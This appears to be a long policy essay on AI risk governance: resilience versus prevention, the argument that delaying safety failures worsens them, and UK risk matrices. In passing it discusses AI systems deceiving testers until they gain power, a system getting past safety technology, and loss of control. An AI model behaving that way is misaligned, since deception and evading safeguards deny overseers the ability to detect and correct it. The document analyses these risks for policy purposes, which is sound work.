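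Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of cybersecurity. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. Defenders, who had better access to the systems under test, used the same tools as attackers and came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a period in the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds took down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

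They regard strict controls on access as a poor alternative. AI has no physical bottleneck like the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable closed ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to license models and perhaps restrict research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

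But a few extra months to prepare may be worthwhile. Suppose that attackers with a new AI tool cost hospitals $1 billion a month for the 18 months it takes the hospitals to fix their defences, or $18 billion in total. If the developer gives hospitals early access and delays public release by three months, and the hospitals use that time well, the total falls to $15 billion. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point, saying that evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare.

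### Objections to the lesson from social media

In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the comparison between social media and AI. It doubts that early regulation would have produced a better online world, since people still disagree about what that would look like, including whether platforms should remove more harmful content or less. Even where most people share a goal, as with data privacy, Congress has failed for years to agree on the means. Laws can also backfire, and ITIF cites a measure against online sex trafficking that it says can put sex workers in danger.

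Frank's history supports part of this. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, so there was little public pressure for strict rules. Both parties later turned against the companies but wanted opposing changes to platforms' legal immunity.

ITIF shows that a call to "regulate early" needs to specify a rule. Its argument is weaker against rules that mainly produce information. In 2010 legislators could not have known how feeds would affect teenagers, but they could have required platforms to give researchers the data to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not favour heavy regulation, say that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it is difficult to trace a harm to a product. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually establish what happened. After regulators revoked Cruise's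 licence, the company lost ground to its rival Waymo. Researchers still disagree about how social media affected its users. Some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others will resemble social media, and learning from failure will work much better where harms are easy to trace.

A March 2025 review from the Internet Governance Project, a research group, raises a different objection. The draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues had warned of severe and potentially "irreversible" harms, but the reviewer found nothing catastrophic among those it listed, which included malware, voice cloning, biased outputs, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. Most were problems people had debated for years in connection with the internet. He concluded that regulators should write rules for particular uses, such as flight control, rather than for advanced models in general.

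The reviewer has a point about the wording, since a report that warns of irreversible harm should say which harm is irreversible and why. But a familiar harm could still grow. Malware is an old problem, and an attack that shut down a thousand hospitals at once would still be malware. The draft's list also included loss of control over AI systems, which the reviewer grouped with ordinary malfunctions such as collapsing bridges.

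The reviewer is most persuasive on history. The draft suggested that anticipatory governance could have made the internet secure, and traced the missed opportunity to the mid-1970s. Personal computers and the internet protocol did not exist then, and nobody knew that a research project would become a global public network. Officials who tried to secure it would probably have protected the telephone monopoly and guessed wrong about most of the threats. The reviewer thinks anticipation can work over three or four years at most. That still leaves room for action on AI, since Bommasani and colleagues describe some experts who expect society-wide harm within months.

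### Where recovery could fall short

The best-known objection to this approach is Bostrom's point that trial and error fails when nobody can recover from the error. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations will test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, and so catch dangerous behaviour early. A system might deceive its testers by behaving well until it has more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Their reply is reasonable for systems that fail in the same way at small and large scale, but much weaker for a system whose worst behaviour appears only when the stakes are high, because early tests would not reveal it.

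Defences may also fall behind. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. In the hospital example, a new model that doubles the monthly damage also doubles the total, to $36 billion, unless hospitals fix their defences faster. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, it is hard to tell, even in cybersecurity, whether AI capabilities favour attackers or defenders, so neither side of the debate over open release has strong evidence.

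Kapoor and Narayanan conceded, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that government investment in resilience had been underwhelming, and that as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. This is their most damaging admission, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the United States struggles with all three. A government that acts too slowly to prevent a failure may also be slow to prepare for it. Policymakers should therefore compare restrictions with the resilience that governments are likely to build, which may be much less than Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

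Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to separate capability from power. A person who reads a model's advice can decide not to act on it, but an agent with access to email, code and payments can take the next step itself. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's May 2026 claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. They found the claim poorly documented and noted that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

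Part of the gap remains because someone still chooses what an agent can access. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that companies would always feel tempted to automate larger tasks from end to end, but that the resulting errors would hold them back. Unreliable agents might provide that check. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote, proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. However, the check works only if the company that deploys an unreliable agent bears the consequences of its mistakes, since a company has less reason to wait when the harm falls on strangers.

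People can support resilience without thinking that AI is normal. The LessWrong reply suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right because AI is abnormal, since slowing down would weaken defenders while their adversaries sped up. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), at the research organisation RAND, starts from the theory that complex systems inevitably have accidents. He argues that countries that manage those accidents well could gain an advantage over their rivals.

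### Evidence that could change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that a more capable model would not, by itself, persuade them that they are wrong, and that a disappointing model shouldn't persuade others to agree with them. They consider the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals, banks or power companies began handing such tasks to agents within months of a new release, the long chain between capability and harm would look much shorter.

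They are also developing a system to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Crossing one of those thresholds would seriously test their theory. If large effects followed almost at once, outside barriers would be weaker than they claim, whereas a delay of several years would support their claim. They have also made narrower predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

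People who favour prevention could learn most from how well the weakest defenders, such as small hospitals and local governments, cope with attacks. If these defenders repaired their systems faster with each new generation of AI, and the worst attacks did not become more damaging, the case for restricting models to prevent cyberattacks would weaken. It would strengthen if the delay between new attacks and working defences grew. Neither trend would settle the dispute about extinction, because even a long run of failures that people survived would provide little evidence about one they could not survive.

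## The argument that postponing a failure can make it worse

People who favour prevention and people who favour resilience disagree about how much to spend on safety, but both assume that a cheap safety measure does some good if it works. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question that assumption in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They accept that AI threatens humanity's existence, but they worry that a measure which only delays a failure gives the system time to become more powerful, so that it does far more damage when it fails. They present this as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion almost nobody wants to accept.

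### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the argument with a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The person watching is certain that she cannot finish the climb. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. The chalk would help her get higher, but she would still fall eventually, and a fall from higher up could kill her. They think it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

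Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. The second is that the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. The fourth, which they call "common decency", is that people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse. It follows that such safety measures have negative expected value and that nobody should adopt them.

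The second and third premises are claims about averages. A climber might land on pillows or on spikes, so a high fall will sometimes do less damage than a low one, but the argument requires only that high falls do more damage on average.

Cappelen and colleagues don't object to every safety measure. Locking a front door, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous burglars. Maintenance checklists for airliners are less clear-cut, since they may have encouraged airlines to fly larger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash. Cappelen and colleagues accept that risk because the benefits of air travel outweigh an occasional crash, but they would worry more if the industry were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people.

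Some people who work on AI safety share the concern behind the third premise. The forum post *Quotes* cites warnings about safety work that backfires, including one from Wei Dai. Dai divides safety problems into those that company leaders and officials can understand and those they tend to miss. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to find the problems they miss.

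### A worked example

Suppose that a failure would kill 10,000 people at the first level of an AI system's power, 100,000 at the second and a million at the third. Without safety measures, the system fails at the first level, but with them it doesn't fail until the third. If the system is certain to fail eventually, the measures have multiplied the number of deaths by 100.

The same measures might also give the system some chance of never failing. If p is the chance that it still fails at the third level, the expected loss is 100 × p, which is less than the original loss of 1 when p is below 1 in 100. Measures that cut p to 1 in 200 reduce the expected loss to 0.5, so the argument against them fails, but measures that cut it only to 1 in 20 leave an expected loss of 5, which is still worse than the early failure.

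If there were a fourth level, where the harm from a failure was 1,000, the chance of failure would have to fall below 1 in 1,000. Safety therefore has to improve at least as fast as the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, the first of which, Optimism, is the view that safety can improve that fast. An optimist can't answer them by predicting fewer disasters, because systems would become more powerful during the longer wait between disasters.

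They see three obstacles to Optimism. Bottlenecking means that every safety mechanism depends at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical switch, which limits how reliable the mechanism can be. The Perfection Barrier means that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. But a powerful system could do a great deal of damage even by acting almost at random.

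The third obstacle, Equilibrium Fluctuation, is meant to answer the hope that more capable AI will also produce better safety tools. Even if AI's abilities to protect and to harm people stay evenly matched on average, one will sometimes get ahead of the other. A brief period in which the ability to harm is ahead could be enough for a disaster, and the later the disaster comes, the worse it will be.

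### Whether failure is certain

One reader on the LessWrong forum asked whether the paper was just assuming its conclusion. That is a little unfair, because Cappelen and colleagues do give reasons for expecting failure. But Bottlenecking and the Perfection Barrier show only that no safeguard is perfect, and the worked example doesn't require a perfect one. It requires the chance of failure to be below 1 in 100.

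Engineers often get better protection by combining imperfect safeguards. The gain depends on whether the safeguards fail independently, as with Wildavsky's backups. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in 10 billion times if they are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Three independent safeguards would be enough to bring the chance well below 1 in 100. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept the point about bottlenecks, citing Cappelen and colleagues. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the ways they could fail, though with notable differences. They analysed the techniques theoretically and did not measure how often any of them fails.

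AI governance is more likely to fail at some point over a longer period. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers whether humanity can survive for a few thousand years alongside extremely powerful AI. Over a thousand years, even a yearly chance of failure of 1 in 1,000 adds up to 63%, and keeping the total below 1% would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000. But few policymakers plan for a thousand years, and over ten years a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to only about 1%.

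The definition of failure also matters. It is much easier to believe that AI will one day cause an accident that kills 10,000 people than to be certain that it will cause one that kills a million, or everyone. The loss of 100 in the example requires certainty about the larger disaster. If safety measures turned a sure loss of 10,000 lives into a small chance of losing a million, they could still be worth having. Cappelen and colleagues call the choice of definition "delicate", and most of the first premise's plausibility comes from setting the threshold low.

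The sequel is more cautious about probability. It assumes that humanity is destroyed only if four layers of protection all fail: scientific barriers to extremely powerful AI, a ban on developing it, success in giving it harmless goals, and the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66%.

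In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) disputes even the weaker claim. Svarc argues that the sequel fails to show that extremely powerful systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that peace between states relies partly on deterrence, which may not work against systems far more powerful than people. They also say that none of their challenges proves that efforts to align AI with human goals will fail. This position is reasonable but much weaker than the first premise of the 2024 argument.

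### Whether an early failure would end the climb

The worked example counts only the first failure. This is accurate if the climber breaks her ankle and never climbs again, but an AI company might repair its system and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this problem under Holism, the reply that people should judge a safety measure by all its consequences, not just by how bad the first failure is.

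In one version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it would make the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but the police clearly should do it, because it would reduce total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The three philosophers reply that AI differs from this case because nobody can be sure that the later disasters are inevitable, and an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them.

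How much this reply helps them depends on the chance, q, that an early failure ends the climb for good. In the three-level example, suppose the system either stops for good after a first failure or goes on to the third level. If it goes on and people still refuse the safety measures, they are certain to suffer the loss of 100. The expected loss without the measures is then 1 + 100 × (1 − q), compared with 100 × p, as before, if people adopt them from the start. But a first failure might lead people to adopt the measures, which would reduce the expected loss from doing without them at first to 1 + 100 × p × (1 − q). The table shows how low p must be for adopting the measures from the start to be better.

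| Chance that an early failure ends the climb | People who carry on never adopt the measures | People who carry on adopt them after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| 50% | Below 51% | Below 2% |
| 10% | Below 91% | Below 10% |

When an early failure has a 50% chance of ending the climb, even mediocre safety measures are worth adopting early if people would otherwise never adopt them. But if people would adopt them after the failure anyway, the measures have to be very good to justify preventing a failure that might have ended the climb. The argument against early safety is therefore strongest when people respond well to failures, and whether they do is disputed.

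*AI Survival Stories* illustrates the danger by imagining that, in 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop further development. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win support for one. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and a small technical change could not easily have prevented it. They concede that preventing a particular accident may still be right, since its direct harm may outweigh the benefit of a slightly higher chance of a ban.

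Sterri and Skjelbred object to this strategy in *Automation and Its Discontents*, another published reply to the sequel. They doubt that it is morally acceptable to raise the risk of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late. Most seriously, a system that deceived its testers until it had enough power would cause no early accident to learn from. They suggest using public anger over rapid job losses instead.

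The sequel responds that it supports neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. It proposes putting more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it happens. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it also makes the case against safety measures much weaker, because governments can draft emergency legislation in advance while still trying to prevent the emergency.

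According to another version of Holism, a worse first failure teaches people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But they admit in a footnote that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a mild fall would change nothing while a serious one would end all climbing for good. If that person is right, a late failure is more likely than an early one to end the climb, and a climber who falls from four feet will start again.

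### Softer falls and benefits along the way

The third reply, Mitigation, is to make the fall less damaging, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. For the largest disasters, they think Mitigation faces the same three obstacles as Optimism. Damage can be easy to cause, but counteracting it takes very precise work, and deaths cannot be reversed.

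Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation can change when failures happen. Suppose a system would certainly fail at the second level, at a cost of 10. A new measure makes it equally likely to fail at the first level, at a cost of 1, or at the third, at a cost of 100. The average level is unchanged, but the expected loss rises from 10 to 50.5. The calculation is right, but they offer no evidence that real measures spread failures out in this way. They also describe an exception, in which handles fixed to the cliff help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall by grabbing them. A measure that both prevents failures and limits the damage may therefore be worth having even if the first failure comes later.

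The calculation should also include benefits gained during the climb. If a system produces medicines and other goods worth 30 before it fails at the third level, the net loss is 70, still far worse than 1. But if safety measures have reduced the chance of that failure to 20%, the expected loss is 20, which is less than the benefits. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such sums are highly speculative, and that a powerful system might create a terrible virus as easily as it might cure cancer. Their doubt is fair when the possible loss is human extinction, but less convincing for smaller disasters, since they themselves weigh the benefits of air travel against the harm from larger crashes.

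### From technical safety to governance

The person watching the climber can only give her the chalk or refuse it, but a government has other options, including the equivalent of ordering her to stop. Another LessWrong reader similarly objected that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause or halt in AI development, which is very different from giving the climber chalk. A pause keeps the system at its present level, so the third premise applies only if the pause ends and development simply resumes. Cappelen and colleagues leave the implications for governance open, but they mention a ban on certain kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

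A pause can also change what happens after it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. What the company learns about safety protects every later model, whereas a climber's chalk does not prevent the eventual fall. In one scenario, the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI is 75% if development runs at full speed. It falls to 8% if the company works on safety first and then follows its original development schedule, up to a year late. If a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100, the expected loss falls from 75 to 8. Someone who was sure that an early failure with a loss of 1 would end the climb would still prefer that failure, since 1 is less than 8.

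The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also starts from 75%. In its model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The two models show how a delay could reduce the final risk, but they can't establish that it would, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

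Some rules can postpone a failure but make it worse when it comes. If a government licenses AI systems after testing them, hospitals and banks may trust licensed systems with larger tasks, and a failure that the tests missed could then do more damage. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who hope to use accidents to win a ban may prefer liability to licensing, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accidents. Liability lets companies release products but makes them pay for any harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, so liability may postpone failures as well. But it would do little to deter a company from risking a disaster that cost more than the company could pay.

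## Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Officials have to prepare for disasters long before anyone settles the argument between these positions. They have limited budgets and face many dangers, from floods to cyberattacks, so they need a way to compare those dangers. Most governments start with a risk matrix, a grid that scores each danger separately on how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

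Saeri and colleagues describe ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by likelihood, and to devote effort in proportion to the expected harm. Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is close to expected loss, but it doesn't specify how to combine the two.

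### From a scenario to a place on the grid

The UK government assesses the most serious dangers to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It also publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies it, counts 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, and explains how officials score them.

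A government department takes charge of each risk and begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible version of the danger and leaves out highly unlikely extremes. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), using this kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health hazards, says that the scenario need not be the most likely outcome.

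The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period and converts that chance into a score.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. This makes scores harder to compare across the two groups. If an accident and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the cyberattack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3.

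Impact also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences mainly determine the score, so mild effects in other categories don't cancel out a large number of deaths. Panels of outside experts review the assessments, and officials plot each risk on a five-by-five grid.

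One scenario is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, assumed to make up to half the population ill. Officials estimate a 5% to 25% chance of this within five years, which gives it a likelihood score of 4, and they rate its impact as catastrophic, which gives it an impact score of 5. They also rate a national power outage as catastrophic, but less likely.

### Where AI appears

The 2023 register was the first to include AI, according to Tech Monitor, and it described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute". The government uses "acute" for sudden events that need an emergency response, such as terrorist attacks, and "chronic" for long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Its current guide lists AI as chronic, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

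Only risks labelled acute get a place on the grid. Officials assess the others separately in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks. They concluded that estimating probabilities works less well for systemic, enduring problems, so they instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. The chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the possibility that someone might use advanced AI to design a biological weapon. It gives no score for likelihood or impact, so readers cannot use it to compare AI with a flood or a pandemic.

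AI can still affect the grid indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The 2026 guide notes, for example, that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) reports that the latest register added seven risks. They include a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a failure of digital systems and interference in British democracy, but none is an AI system itself going wrong.

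A grid can easily miss a danger that works by making other dangers slightly worse. Suppose AI raises the chance of each of 20 unrelated disasters from 1.5% to 3% over the same period. Each disaster still scores 3, so the grid doesn't change, but the chance that at least one happens rises from 26% to 46%.

The omission is harder to defend for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would need an emergency response. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister replied that the register treats AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department covers loss of control in a separate AI risk register (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

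Officials would struggle to score the risk of an AI catastrophe. The House of Lords Library describes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents. The Journal (2023) reported that, according to a government paper from October 2023, many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely, but there was not enough evidence to rule it out. A department could give that threat a likelihood score of 1, which covers probabilities from 1 in 600 to 1 in a billion. If it instead used the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities would score 4, in the same square as the pandemic. The survey estimate covers harm worldwide and assumes no new protections, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the choice of source could move AI from the bottom of the grid almost to the top.

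### How a matrix can mislead

A risk matrix can rank dangers in the wrong order even when the estimates are accurate. The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which the risk analyst Tony Cox published in 2008.

| | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Risk B | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

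Risk A kills five times as many people on average as Risk B, but B's score is more than twice as high. Adding the likelihood and impact scores instead of multiplying them would still put B ahead, by 7 to 6.

The scores go wrong because a step in severity is larger than a step in likelihood. B is 200 times as likely as A, which the grid records as three steps, each a factor of about six. A kills 1,000 times as many people as B, but the grid records that as only two steps, each a factor of about 32. Counting every step equally therefore gives too little weight to severity.

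The British likelihood bands don't remove the problem. Over five years, A has a 0.5% chance of happening and would score 2 for likelihood, while B has a 67% chance and would score 5. If their impact scores stayed at 5 and 3, multiplying the scores would still put B ahead, at 15 to A's 10. But the government's guide plots the two scores without giving a rule for multiplying them, so a minister looking at the grid could decide that A deserved more attention.

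Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. As Talbot (2018) summarises the critique, a matrix can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes and sometimes lead to decisions worse than random. Even a simple grid can lead to such decisions. Suppose it has two levels of likelihood, split at 50%, and two levels of damage, split at $500 million. It rates a risk as medium if one score is high, and low if neither is.

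| Chance | Damage | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100 million | $65 million | Medium |
| 37.5% | $375 million | $141 million | Low |
| 10% | $650 million | $65 million | Medium |

The grid rates the risk with the largest expected loss as the least serious. Using it to choose between the middle risk and either of the others would always give the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin, since a coin would be right half the time.

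This happens when the more likely dangers are also the less severe ones. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. Disasters often fit this pattern, since small floods and minor cyberattacks happen far more often than enormous ones.

Because impact scores stop at 5, a matrix can also show a risk shrinking when more capable AI is making it grow, which is the case that people who favour strict prevention fear most. On the British scale, a disaster that kills a million people scores 5, and so does one that kills 100 million. Suppose better governance cuts the five-year chance of an AI disaster from 0.3% to 0.15%, while greater capability raises the number of deaths from one million to 100 million. The likelihood score falls from 2 to 1 and the impact score stays at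 5, so the risk appears to have shrunk, although expected deaths have risen from 3,000 to 150,000.

### Limits on what enters the assessment

Some dangers may be excluded before any ranking takes place. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that the UK's classified assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They argue that this excludes the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI poses.

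The UK government's published method only partly matches that description. It uses the two-year period for malicious risks but looks five years ahead for accidents, which would include an unintended loss of control. The 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, an earlier edition, also looked five years ahead. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report for the rule, so they may be describing an older version of the assessment.

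The guide's published explanation of the method doesn't include a floor of 1 in 100,000, and its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 20,000 over five years, far below the 1 in 500 at the top of that band. The classified assessment could still apply such a floor.

A fixed probability floor would be a poor rule for the most severe dangers because it ignores how many people they would kill. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected toll of 40,000 deaths a year. The rule would drop that disaster but keep Risk B, which has an expected toll of 200.

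For AI, the floor probably matters less than the time limit because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, some forecasts put the danger well above 1 in 100,000. A time limit can exclude even a danger that everyone considers likely. If experts expected a disaster in eight years and the defences took six years to build, officials would need to start within two years. An assessment that looked only five years ahead would put the disaster's likelihood close to zero until it was too late to finish the defences.

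The published method also has departments leave highly unlikely extremes out of their scenarios, but the guide gives no number for "highly unlikely", so much depends on what officials find plausible. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which covers the government's own use of AI, gives nearly the opposite advice. It tells departments to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". That is a sensible way to begin because it lets officials examine a scenario before they discard it as implausible.

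### The pandemic that Britain prepared for

COVID-19 exposed a different weakness. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the ranking was right to treat pandemics as a leading danger. But Mengesha and colleagues report that the preparations did not account for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Having sick people stay home works much less well when many of those spreading the disease feel healthy.

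In its Module 1 report, published in July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and instead assess a wider range of scenarios, including ways different risks might combine. The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2023 review of the national risk assessment had already called for a wider range of scenarios.

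The government has changed some of this. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The government has also held the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history and issued guidance on how emergencies affect vulnerable people. In *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that officials are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks whenever they update the assessment.

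The Cabinet Office has not finished carrying out the central recommendation. It still describes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, but is reviewing the method so that officials can consider several. It plans to start applying the lessons in 2027, at least two and a half years after the Inquiry reported.

The delay matters for AI because the government also tests its emergency capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026 it examined 23 of them and, for the first time, set up a team to challenge the results. Mengesha and colleagues would rather plan around what governments can do than around which disaster is most likely. They call this testing the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. That claim seems too strong, since the science department has its own AI risk register and the government commissioned RAND to study emergency responses to loss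 of control. But by testing itself against existing scenarios, the government will learn little about an AI emergency that none of them describes.

Writing more scenarios can also produce too many to develop. Mengesha and colleagues vary each type of AI crisis along three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. Doing the same for all 87 standalone risks in the register would produce 696 scenarios. Officials would have to choose among them and could again choose the wrong ones, but they would at least be less likely to base all their preparations on one virus.

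### What matrices do well

The case for matrices is mostly practical. The UK government argues that common scales let businesses and emergency planners compare very different threats and decide which to tackle. A busy hospital manager can see from the grid that a pandemic deserves more attention than a minor local hazard. Talbot, who accepts many of Cox's criticisms, still finds matrices effective for presenting data and getting quick results from a workshop. Alexander Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that organisations also use matrices to justify a proposal and to rescore a risk after adding a safeguard. People can more easily challenge a decision when they can see the scores behind it.

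Some of the faults come from careless design. *Developing and Using Risk Matrices* (Prince, 2005) says that safety engineers have long valued risk matrices as a simple way to sort risks but often build and use them incorrectly. The British grid avoids one common mistake by attaching percentages to its likelihood scores. Without percentages, two people who agree that an accident is "improbable" may have very different chances in mind.

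The government also keeps stockpiles and expert response teams that can help in many emergencies, much as Wildavsky recommended, rather than preparing separately for each square of the grid. If a backup generator keeps a hospital running after either a storm or a cyberattack, it matters less whether officials ranked the storm or the cyberattack higher.

These are good reasons to use a matrix to draw up a list of dangers and explain it to the public, but much weaker reasons to use one to set a budget. The break-even probability for the same precaution is ten times lower against a $1 trillion disaster than against a $100 billion one. If both disasters score 5 for impact, a finance minister can't tell from the grid which threshold applies, and would need the damage estimates that officials used to produce the score.

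## Limits that tighten as the possible harm grows

On a risk matrix, all disasters above a certain size get the same impact score. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and flood defences often use a societal risk limit, which has no top score and permits accidents less often the more people they would kill. Several AI laws and company policies have borrowed part of this approach. They now state how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely such a harm must be kept.

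### Accident frequency against deaths

Engineers draw these limits on a chart called an FN-curve, which shows how often (F) an activity is likely to cause an accident that kills at least a given number of people (N). A hypothetical chemical plant might have a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that kills at least one person, a 1 in 2,000 chance of one that kills at least ten, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that kills at least 50. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant passes if its whole curve stays below that line.

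In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

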